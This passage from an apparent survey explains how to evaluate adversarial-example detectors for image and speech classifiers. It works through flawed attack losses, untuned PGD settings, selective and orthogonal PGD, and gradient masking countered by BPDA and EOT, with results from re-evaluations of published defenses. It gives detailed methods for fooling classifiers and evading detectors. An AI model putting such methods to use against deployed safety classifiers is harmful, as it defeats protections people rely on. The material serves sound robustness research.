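The obvious repair for the integrated version is to replace the second line of the loss with $h_{f(x')}(x')$, the score from the detector that the system actually consults. Tramèr and colleagues rejected this because the classifier might switch from one wrong label to another during the attack, wasting the progress made against the first detector. They instead fixed a target class $t$ and maximized

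$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(x') & \text{if } \ell_t(x') < \kappa, \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \ell_t(x') = z(x')_t - \max_{i \ne t} z(x')_i.$$

The attack raises the target's lead until it reaches a small positive margin $\kappa$, then optimizes only against the target's detector. Raising the classifier's confidence further would not help because the defense does not use it. The loss can drop when the attack switches from one line to the other, but each step still works toward a condition the attack has not yet met.

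For the generative version, they used the same construction with detector scores in place of logits. The attack first makes $h_t$ the highest score, then raises it further to pass the threshold. They ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 5 percent false positive rate and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Version | Designers' attack | Corrected attack |
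|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The result for the generative version also points to a weakness in its training. The PGD attacks used in training were optimized only to raise the scores of wrong classes. An attacker can also change the label by lowering the true class's score, but the designers didn't train the detectors against this or include it in the published attack loss. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training every detector on attacked versions of every image might give a stronger defense.

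Neither version's accuracy fell to zero, but Tramèr and colleagues thought another attack was unlikely to reduce it much further. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. When Yin and colleagues altered images to raise a detector's score, without tightly limiting the changes, the results looked like members of the detector's class, as earlier work had found for robust models. The corrected attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes, and running it with 200 steps and 10 random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

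That last check is the most concrete, but it only tests the search. Yin and colleagues' detectors had passed similar checks, so support for the new figures depends mainly on the argument that the attack now optimizes the right objective. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the accuracy could go lower, especially for the generative version.

### Attacking every wrong class in turn

A multi-targeted attack runs a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeps the best result. Gowal and colleagues proposed it to solve a different problem, in classifiers without detectors. The margin loss is consistent there, but the search can get stuck on a wrong class that it cannot reach.

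They illustrate this with a single input value and three classes. Moving the input to the right brings one wrong class's score closer to the true class's, but never above it within the budget. Moving it to the left makes the other wrong class score highest. PGD on the margin loss moves in whichever direction increases the loss at its random starting point, so it fails half the time with one start and a quarter of the time with two. Attacking each wrong class once always succeeds.

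In a million trials with random linear classifiers of this kind, ordinary PGD with two starts found an existing adversarial example 96.16 percent of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the rate was 92.39 percent. The multi-targeted attack found one every time. Gowal and colleagues prove that it always will for linear models if it has at least one start per wrong class and the set of allowed inputs is convex. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, and can construct cases where ordinary PGD does better.

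Robey and colleagues prove more generally that if the highest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is positive, the corresponding image is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. This holds for any network, but it assumes the attacker can find the maximum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the underlying criticism of losses such as cross-entropy.

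Robey and colleagues' version of the attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, on nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their attack used 30 steps and a single start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. An existing targeted attack did equally well or slightly better with 30 steps, so the strong results seem to come from targeting each class rather than from the new algorithm.

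Targeted attacks have a second advantage against a detector, because choosing the label in advance also determines which detector score matters. The main drawback is the extra computation. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so running 100 steps for each takes 900 steps per image, and ImageNet would take 99,900. Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the wrong classes with the highest logits, which saves time but could miss the only class for which the attack succeeds.

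### Four goals in one sum

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a detector with two tests that seem to place conflicting demands on an attacker. The first adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much. The second runs PGD on the image and rejects it if changing the label, either to a chosen class or to any other class, takes too many steps. Ordinary photographs tend to pass both tests because they withstand random noise but lie close to a class boundary in a few directions that gradients can find. An adversarial example just past the boundary fails the noise test, and one far past it fails the step count.

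Their adaptive attack minimized $\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$, where

- $L_1$ is small when the classifier gives the image the target label,
- $L_2$ is the average change in the class probabilities under noise,
- $L_3$ is small when one gradient step toward a random other class gives the image that class's label, and
- $L_4$ is small when one gradient step away from the target class removes the target label.

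On ImageNet, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the detector caught at least 49 percent of the resulting examples at a false positive rate of 20 percent. Yu and colleagues plotted the terms during the attack and found that $L_2$ returned to its low starting value while $L_3$ never fell far enough. They concluded that an attacker could not pass both tests at once.

The plot shows only that this attack could not make both terms small. An adversarial example that passes both tests could still exist, and ordinary photographs routinely pass both. An attack that minimizes a sum can also lower the total by reducing one term while another still fails its test. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that $L_1$, which the designers had deliberately weighted to dominate, left the other terms little influence on the result.

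$L_3$ is also stricter than the detector. Suppose the detector accepts any image whose label PGD can change within 20 steps. An image that needs five steps passes easily, but $L_3$ still penalizes it because one step did not change its label. The attack may then make the image less stable under noise to improve on a test the image already passes.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the evaluation's PGD code left out the sign operation, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which varies widely for cross-entropy. They thought this explained why the attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 percent with the margin loss, although the two losses usually differ by a few points at most. The designers said they had omitted the sign intentionally. The detector's step count used the same code, which made it a poor measure of distance to the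 boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think standard PGD would probably have made the detector stronger.

Their own attack did not combine the goals in a loss at all. They ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get an adversarial example $x'$ that the classifier labeled with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha) x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

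Every point on this line stays within the budget because both ends do. Points near $x'$ withstand noise but are too far from the boundary to pass the step-count test, while points closer to the boundary pass that test but may fail the noise test. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 points along the line. This took several minutes per image because the detector runs PGD on each point, and it sometimes missed a point that a finer search would have found.

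They replaced this with a binary search. If only the noise test passes, the search moves toward the boundary, and if only the step count passes, it moves away. If both fail, the attack starts again with a new $x'$. The search runs the detector's actual tests, so it doesn't count progress on a substitute objective as success.

This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that logit matching might also have worked, but did not try it.

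### When can an evaluator stop?

A designer could fairly object that critics can always ask for a stronger loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) partly supports this. It found no single loss that was reliable on every classifier, and switching from cross-entropy to another loss partway through an attack lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the second loss. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so no approved list of losses could establish that an evaluation was strong enough.

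Requiring a consistent loss is a weaker demand than requiring the strongest possible one. A designer can check for consistency by looking for an image that would score highly and still fail as an attack, and both flaws in Yin and colleagues' losses can be seen from the formulas. Correcting them lowered robust accuracy by 18 and 19 points, far more than alternating losses does on ordinary classifiers. Once the loss is consistent, and longer searches and different methods give nearly the same result, an evaluator can reasonably stop and report the figure as an estimate.

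In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct check: plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they keep the network's hidden layers but train a new final layer with two classes. One class contains the image and slightly altered copies, and the other contains copies altered as much as the attack budget allows. The copies in the second class are known adversarial examples, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original defense.

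A detector needs two versions of this test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted examples, and the attack has to find an accepted example. In the second, the detector rejects them, and the attack has to find a rejected one. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed, including all three that involved detectors. One of these detectors, by Yang and colleagues, had not been independently re-evaluated. Its designers' attack ignored the detector and scored 26 and 63 percent on the two versions. An attack that also matched a clean image's internal features scored 99 percent and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99 percent to below 12 percent.

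Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Zimmermann and colleagues describe an evaluation that passed even though its attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the true label. When the classifier had already mislabeled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test did not detect this error because the planted classifier labels every clean image correctly. That classifier also has only one wrong class, so the test would probably miss a loss like Yin and colleagues', which fails by raising the score of one wrong class when the system is checking another.

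## Attack settings left untuned

A consistent attack loss is highest at a successful attack, but whether the search finds one depends on the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. If the evaluator leaves these at poor values, the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, and the defense appears more robust than it is. Attacks on detectors often have another setting, a weight that balances fooling the classifier against evading the detector, which can be harder to tune than the rest.

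### Ten steps that were too short

Ensemble Diversity, a 2019 defense by Pang and colleagues, has no detector, so it shows the effect of the ordinary attack settings alone. It trains several networks together to rank the wrong classes differently, so that one altered image is less likely to fool them all. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

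Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason this training should hinder an ordinary gradient attack. They used the designers' code and trained networks, changing only the attack. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (10 steps of $\epsilon/10$) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
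| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of the second attack | 0% |

Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ can move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$ in total, but PGD starts each pixel at a random point in an allowed range $2\epsilon$ wide. A pixel that starts $0.6\epsilon$ below its original value can get no higher than $0.4\epsilon$ above it. Roughly half of all pixels start on the opposite side of their original value from the edge the attack moves them toward, so they can't reach that edge.

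This may explain why, in the designers' results, the basic iterative method (PGD started from the clean image) tended to beat PGD started from a random point, although the two attacks are otherwise identical. Tramèr and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the attacks had not converged, meaning that more steps would have improved them. They were also suspicious because the ensemble kept 30.4 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.02, compared with 27.8 percent for a leading network trained on adversarial examples.

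The designers tested against many attacks, but three were PGD, the basic iterative method and a variant with momentum, all run for ten steps. When one of these fails, the others probably will too. The designers also ran C&W for 1,000 iterations, which is somewhat low for an attack that must also search for its constant $c$.

For the last two rows of the table, Tramèr and colleagues used the Brendel-Bethge attack, which works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts with a heavily altered image that the network already mislabels, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels toward the original. It found images that PGD did not find, no matter how long PGD ran.

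### When has an attack converged?

The usual check is to increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. For Ensemble Diversity, accuracy levelled off at 10 percent after 250 steps, but the true figure was 0. A plateau therefore shows only that more steps of the same attack would not lower accuracy further. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack can show whether the original attack was too weak.

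Running an attack several times helps when its success depends on the starting point. An attacker needs only one success per image, so the evaluator should count an image as broken if any run works. If each run had an independent 30 percent chance of success, at least one of five runs would succeed 83 percent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar effect with another ensemble defense, based on error-correcting codes, with a reported accuracy of 57 percent. A better loss function brought accuracy below 20 percent. It fell below 5 percent when they attacked each wrong class in turn, ran each attack five times and accepted a success at any step, not just the last.

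Thorough searches take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, a 2025 paper, reports that the recommended number of PGD iterations for a single image is in the thousands, and proposes a way to stop sooner. When PGD uses a fixed step size and only the sign of the gradient, it can return to an image it has already visited. It then repeats the same cycle, so stopping there gives the same result as continuing. The stopping rule saves time but doesn't make the attack stronger, whereas a smaller step might have escaped the cycle.

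Some recent detector papers use more generous attack settings than Ensemble Diversity's designers did. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps of 2/255, enough to move a pixel five times as far as the budget allows. It also uses a 100-step attack with a decreasing step size. All its attacks target both the detector and the classifier, but they are all gradient attacks, so they could still fail together.

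### The weight between two goals

The most common way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to minimize a weighted sum over the allowed images:

$$L(f, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x').$$

In this formula, $L$ is low when the classifier gives the target class $t$ a high score, and $g$ is low when the detector scores the image as normal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evading the detector counts in the search. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack produces misclassified images that the detector rejects. If it is too large, the detector accepts the images but the classifier labels them correctly.

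Bryniarski and colleagues call the resulting failure perturbation waste. The attack uses its limited budget to satisfy one of the two conditions by more than necessary, and the altered image fails the other.

The table shows three invented images that an attack might find. $L$ is the highest logit of any other class minus the target class's logit, so the attack must bring $L$ below 0. The detector accepts an image if $g$ is below 0.

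| Altered image | $L$ | $g$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 5 | Target label, but rejected |
| B | 5 | −10 | Accepted, but without the target label |
| C | −1 | −1 | Successful attack |

Image C has a lower weighted sum than A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and a lower sum than B only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.67. No value satisfies both, so a perfect search would always return A or B.

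Even when a successful image minimizes $L + \lambda g$ for some $\lambda$, the search may not reach it with that value. Suppose that at the clean image, a small step toward the target class lowers $L$ by 1 and raises $g$ by 10. The sum falls only if $\lambda$ is below 0.1, so with a larger weight the search won't take this step. Later, the target class has a comfortable lead but the detector still rejects the image. A step that would now help lowers $g$ by 2 and raises $L$ by 5, so the sum falls only if $\lambda$ is above 2.5. Bryniarski and colleagues conclude that in the worst case an attacker would have to retune $\lambda$ during a single search. Running the attack several times with different weights doesn't solve this, because each run still uses one value throughout.

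The sign operation in PGD makes the balance even cruder, because at any pixel where the two goals conflict, the larger weighted gradient sets the direction and the smaller one has no effect on that step.

Leaving out $\lambda$ is the same as setting it to 1. The adaptive attack in *USAD* maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with no weight on the statistic. The detector compares sets of images, so the formula sums the classifier's loss over all $N$ images but subtracts a single statistic for the whole set. Unless the statistic also grows with $N$, the detector has less influence on the attack as the set gets larger.

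An attack can fail for reasons other than a poorly chosen weight. The speech recognition detector that Tramèr and colleagues examined checks whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers' adaptive attack used one weight for both fooling the transcription and fooling the check, and it sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. Without that limit, a working attack would always succeed, because it could eventually drown out the original recording. Tramèr and colleagues first suspected the shared weight, but their own attack also used a single weight and succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector. They then suspected an error in the original attack code but could not check, because the designers had not released it.

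Sometimes an attack needs no detector term in its loss. Tramèr and colleagues tried to attack a generative classifier with a rejection step by minimizing the detector's score directly, but this was slow and did not work. On MNIST, with the classifier's random choices fixed, they instead ran PGD on the classifier alone and stopped at the first step whose image also fooled the detector. This succeeded on every image.

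### Selective steps

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two attacks that need no $\lambda$. The simpler one, selective PGD, works on one goal at a time:

1. Run the classifier on the current image $x_i$.
2. If the label is not yet $t$, step against $\nabla L$, the gradient of the classifier's loss. If the label is $t$, step against $\nabla g$, the gradient of the detector's score.
3. Project the result back into the budget and repeat.

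The attack never adds the classifier's and detector's gradients, so their relative sizes don't matter. It also stops raising the classifier's confidence in the target label as soon as the classifier assigns that label to the image. The corrected attack on Yin and colleagues' per-class detectors had the same structure, except that it switched to the detector only after the target label led by a small margin.

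An attack that alternates between the classifier's gradient and the detector's can also fail if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A step that fools the classifier then makes the image easier to detect, and the next step, which makes it harder to detect, restores the original label. The attack can repeat this cycle until it runs out of steps.

### Orthogonal steps

Orthogonal PGD tries to prevent this by removing the part of each step that would affect the other goal:

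1. Compute both $\nabla L$ and $\nabla g$ at the current image, and check the label.
2. If the label is not yet $t$, subtract from $\nabla L$ its projection onto $\nabla g$, the part of $\nabla L$ that lies along $\nabla g$. If the label is $t$, subtract from $\nabla g$ its projection onto $\nabla L$.
3. Step against the result, project the image back into the budget and repeat.

While the attack is working on the classifier, the adjusted direction is

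$$v = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\, \nabla g.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, with $\nabla L = (1, -1)$ and $\nabla g = (-1, 2)$. Their dot product is −3 and the squared length of $\nabla g$ is 5, so the projection of $\nabla L$ onto $\nabla g$ is $-\tfrac{3}{5}(-1, 2) = (0.6, -1.2)$. Subtracting it from $\nabla L$ gives $v = (0.4, 0.2)$, which is at right angles to $\nabla g$.

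The table shows, to first order, how a small step of size $\eta$ against each of several directions changes the two scores. The last two rows show mistakes an evaluator could easily make.

| Direction | Vector | Change in $L$ | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of $L$ | (1, −1) | $-2\eta$ | $+3\eta$ |
| Orthogonal step | (0.4, 0.2) | $-0.2\eta$ | 0 |
| Projection taken the wrong way round | (2.5, −2.5) | $-5\eta$ | $+7.5\eta$ |
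| Signs of the orthogonal step | (1, 1) | 0 | $-\eta$ |

The third row comes from a possible misreading of the 2021 preprint. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote the projection as $\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L} \nabla g$, which usually means the projection of $\nabla g$ onto $\nabla L$. Subtracting that from $\nabla L$ only rescales $\nabla L$ or, in some cases, reverses it, so the detector's score still changes. They also state that the result is orthogonal to $\nabla g$, which makes the intended formula clear. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) wrote the projection the same way in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*.

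In the last row, the evaluator applies the sign operation of ordinary $L_\infty$ PGD after the projection. The step is meant to lower $L$ without changing $g$, but it does the reverse. The preprint's update formula has no sign operation.

Avoiding the conflict also slows the attack. In the example, the orthogonal step lowers $L$ only a tenth as fast as the plain gradient. In general, it lowers $L$ $1 - \cos^2\theta$ times as fast, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients are exactly opposed, the attack can't move.

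### Three detectors that had looked strong

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on three detectors, and the orthogonal version alone on a fourth, based on steganalysis.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the honeypot defense, which lures attacks toward planted patterns, or trapdoors. On CIFAR-10, the trapdoors are sets of randomly placed 3-by-3 squares. The fast gradient sign method lowered the classifier's accuracy to 6 percent, but the detector recognized the attack images with an AUC of 0.994. Shan and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, attacks would resemble the trapdoors, and they tested attackers who knew about the defense. But an attack designed to lower the detector's score as well may avoid the trapdoors.

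Dense Layer Analysis, by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to recognize adversarial examples from activations in the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, by Tian and colleagues, compares the classifier's output with that of a twin network that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. Tian and colleagues expected adversarial examples to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes, where a slight shift in the boundary would change their label but not the label of an ordinary image.

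The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. SR@5 and SR@50 are the success rates when the detector's false positive rate is set to 5 and 50 percent.

| Detector | Original claim, SR@5 | Selective, SR@5 | Orthogonal, SR@5 | Selective, SR@50 | Orthogonal, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot defense | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
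| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |

The two "at most" figures are rough because the designers reported their worst results as accuracy (73.9 percent) for Dense Layer Analysis and as AUC for the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, not as success rates at 5 percent false positives. The gaps are large enough that this imprecision hardly matters.

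The abstract of the 2022 conference version, by Bryniarski and colleagues, reports 0 percent accuracy and 0 percent detection for all four detectors. At the 5 percent false positive rate, this matches the figures for a budget of 8/255, where the best attack always succeeded, but not the figures for a budget of 0.01.

Neither attack was best against every defense. The orthogonal version did far better on the honeypot defense at the loose threshold, but on Dense Layer Analysis it succeeded only 37 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the simpler selective version. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the two gradients were often almost opposite on this detector, so the projection removed most of each step. An evaluator who had run only the orthogonal attack would have reported that the detector stopped 63 percent of attacks.

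### Later evaluations with the same attacks

Bryniarski and colleagues warned that their attack, orthogonal PGD, might not suit every defense and should not be applied blindly. Later results in *A Few Large Shifts* support this warning. The paper tests its detector on CIFAR-10 with both orthogonal PGD and a weighted-sum attack, at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

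| Attack | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 1$ | 20.7% | 68.5% |

The older weighted-sum attack was stronger at every weight. Conflicting gradients may explain why. In the same paper, the gradients for fooling the classifier and for lowering one of the detector's two scores had a median cosine of −0.762 across 1,000 successful PGD examples, and they conflicted in 99.8 percent of cases. At the median angle, the projection removes 58 percent of each step's first-order progress.

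The sweep also seems to have stopped too early. In the table, robust accuracy was still falling at $\lambda = 1$, the largest weight tested. The differences at 5 percent false positives are small next to the variation between runs, but the fall from 73.0 to 68.5 at 50 percent is harder to attribute to that variation. The obvious next step would be to try weights of 2, 4 and 8. The paper lists stronger optimization and restarts as future work.

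Results from a poorly suited attack can also spread when later papers copy them. *A Few Large Shifts* compares its detector with Dense Layer Analysis, for which it reports a robust accuracy of 62.6 percent at a budget of 0.01. This equals 100 percent minus the 37.4 percent success rate of orthogonal PGD. The selective attack would have given 17 percent, a figure that Lapid and colleagues include in their own comparison. Even 17 percent is probably too high, because Bryniarski and colleagues aimed each attack at one randomly chosen class, and an attack aimed at a different class might have succeeded where that one failed.

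Lapid and colleagues began with detectors that separated clean images from PGD examples with an AUC of 1.00 on all three datasets. Selective and orthogonal PGD had average success rates between 84 and 99 percent against these detectors at 5 percent false positives. The researchers then trained the detectors further on fresh orthogonal PGD examples, and the average success rate fell to 2 percent or less at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

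When Lapid and colleagues varied the attack budget, the attacks generally succeeded more often at smaller budgets. That can't be true of the best possible attack, because an attacker with a large budget may use any image that a smaller budget allows. The attack at 16/255 must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. Training against a strong attack is still sensible, and the detectors may well have improved.

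The step size may be part of the reason. Lapid and colleagues report 100 steps of size 0.03, nearly half of the 16/255 budget. If each step moved pixels by that full amount, as in ordinary $L_\infty$ PGD, the attack would have skipped the small changes that the detectors were worse at detecting. The attack's loss leveled off at a high value after a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues took as a sign of robustness, but overly large steps can cause the same plateau. Repeating the test with smaller steps would help distinguish robustness from a poorly tuned attack. Lapid and colleagues could also count every image that had beaten the detector at a smaller budget as a success at the larger one, which would require no new attack.

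Attacks with more than two goals have more weights to set. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an attack on twelve deepfake detectors at once. The attack minimizes a weighted sum of the detectors' scores, with weights tuned to how hard each detector is to fool. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a single attack that targets all of a network's layers at once and evaded several existing detectors.

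## Gradient masking in detectors

A well-tuned attack with a consistent loss can still fail if the gradients do not lead it toward an adversarial example, a problem called gradient masking. The defense looks robust because attacks such as PGD and C&W miss the adversarial examples, but an attacker who searches differently can find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses in 2018 and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

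### How gradients fail

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of gradient masking. One is shattered gradients, which occur when a step in the defense makes the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. For example, if a defense rounds pixel values to one decimal place, 0.41 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so a small change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. Numerical errors can cause the same problem by accident. The ballot-reading networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) often gave one class a probability of 1, and limited floating-point precision then produced gradients of zero.

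Gradients are stochastic when a defense makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks to about $10^{-15}$ of its original size.

Detectors are prone to these problems because their designers often don't need gradients. Neural classifiers learn by gradient descent, so most of their steps have to be differentiable, but a detector added afterward can use almost any calculation, differentiable or not.

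| Step in a detector | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Accept-or-reject threshold | Zero except at the threshold |
| Counts of rounded pixel differences | Zero until a difference moves to another bin |
| Distances to the nearest clean images | Misleading once the set of neighbors changes |
| Rank among the scores of clean images | Zero between ranks |
| Repeated random passes | Different on every run |

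The threshold does little to hinder a white-box attacker, who can work on the score $g(x)$ instead of the final decision. Some other steps also do little to stop the attack. Li and Li proposed blurring each image with a 3-by-3 averaging filter, which stopped 80 percent of low-confidence C&W examples from fooling the classifier. But averaging is differentiable, so an attacker can treat the filter as another network layer. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier together, they needed no extra distortion.

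### A stand-in on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the system, and the backward pass works back from the output to find how each pixel affects it. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, changes only the backward pass:

1. Find a differentiable function that behaves roughly like the troublesome step $p$. If $p$ is a filter whose output looks much like its input, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is often good enough.
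2. Run the real defense, including $p$, on the current image.
3. Work backward through the defense, using the stand-in's derivative in place of $p$'s.
4. Update the image and return to step 2.

With the identity as the stand-in, the approximation for a detector that computes $g(p(x))$ is

$$\nabla_x\, g(p(x)) \approx \nabla_u\, g(u)\big|_{u = p(x)}.$$

Suppose $p$ rounds pixels to one decimal place, and the detector's score rises by 5 for each unit of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 0.4. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA gives 5, so the attack lowers the pixel in steps of 0.02. The first three steps leave the rounded value at 0.4. The fourth brings the pixel to 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, and the score falls by 0.5.

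Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes worked much less well than using it only on the backward pass, or did not work at all. PixelDefend is a filter that uses a generative model to move images back toward ordinary ones. BPDA, with the identity function as the stand-in, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46 percent to 9 percent. Some detector designers now use BPDA themselves. For example, *A Few Large Shifts* applies it to a step that converts scores to ranks.

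When no stand-in is obvious, an attacker can average the gradients at many nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues did this with k-Winners-Take-All, a classifier that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and is discontinuous by design. Averaging over 20,000 random points at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 13.1 percent to 0. For a version also trained on adversarial examples, accuracy fell from 50 percent to 0.16 percent.

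### Averaging over random choices

The usual repair for stochastic gradients is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker draws $n$ settings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the defense's random choices, computes the gradient for each and moves along the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[g_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x\, g_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, g_{r_i}(x).$$

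The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 samples give about a tenth of the error of one.

A 2018 defense randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. Its designers' best attack left it with 32.8 percent accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random choices, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. However, EOT does not correct a poorly chosen loss function. Roth and colleagues averaged over noise when they attacked their own detector, but their loss still rewarded excessive confidence.

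Gradients are harder to recover through long chains of computation. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that its generator network can produce, which it finds by many steps of gradient descent. To avoid differentiating through those steps, Athalye and colleagues searched directly among the generator's outputs for images that fooled the classifier. They always found one on MNIST, but Defense-GAN's own search is imperfect and altered these images so that they no longer fooled the classifier. BPDA succeeded against the full defense only 45 percent of the time.

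### Counting pixel differences

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treated their detector's lack of gradients as an advantage. Attackers had evaded neural network detectors by attacking them much like classifiers, but Liu and colleagues argued that nobody could do this directly to their detector because it was not a neural network.

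Their detector uses a method called SPAM, which subtracts each pixel from its neighbor in eight directions and counts how often each difference from −3 to 3 follows another. Adversarial changes disturb the regular patterns found in photographs. With sequences of three differences, SPAM produces 686 features, which an ensemble of simple linear classifiers uses to decide whether the image is adversarial.

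The counts block gradients because a difference that moves from 2 to 2.3 is still in the same bin. Bryniarski and colleagues made each difference contribute its own value divided by the bin's value, so 2.3 contributes 1.15 instead of 1. Whole-number differences still contribute exactly 1, but the total now changes smoothly within a bin. (As printed, the formula divides by zero for the bin at 0, so the code presumably handles that bin differently.)

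The designers' best attack had succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.01, orthogonal PGD succeeded 98.8 percent of the time at a 5 percent false positive rate and 54 percent of the time at a 50 percent false positive rate. At a budget of 8/255, the figures were 100 and 62 percent. The attack could not easily push the detector's scores below those of the original images, so its AUC stayed close to 0.5.

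However, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a three-layer neural network trained on SPAM features instead of rebuilding the original ensemble, which they argued was not essential to the proposal. Their result is good evidence that SPAM features alone do not make a detector secure, but it does not measure the published detector's success rate. The ensemble might still reject an image that fools the network. They could have tested this by running the finished images through the ensemble, which requires no gradients.

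The formulas in the re-evaluation also use pairs of differences, which would give 98 features, while Liu and colleagues used triplets. Liu and colleagues also proposed a larger set of 34,671 features, which Bryniarski and colleagues did not test because they expected it to add little.

### Randomly switching off parts of the network

Feinman and colleagues' second detector runs the classifier many times with different units randomly switched off, a technique called dropout. It rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities on run $r$, the uncertainty over $R$ runs is

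$$U(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lVert F_r(x) \rVert_2^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} F_r(x) \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

$U$ is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. With two classes and two runs that give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, $U$ is 0.02, which is the threshold Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST. At that threshold, the detector caught 96 percent of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples with under 1 percent false positives. It also caught 75 percent of the examples from an oblivious C&W attack on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10.

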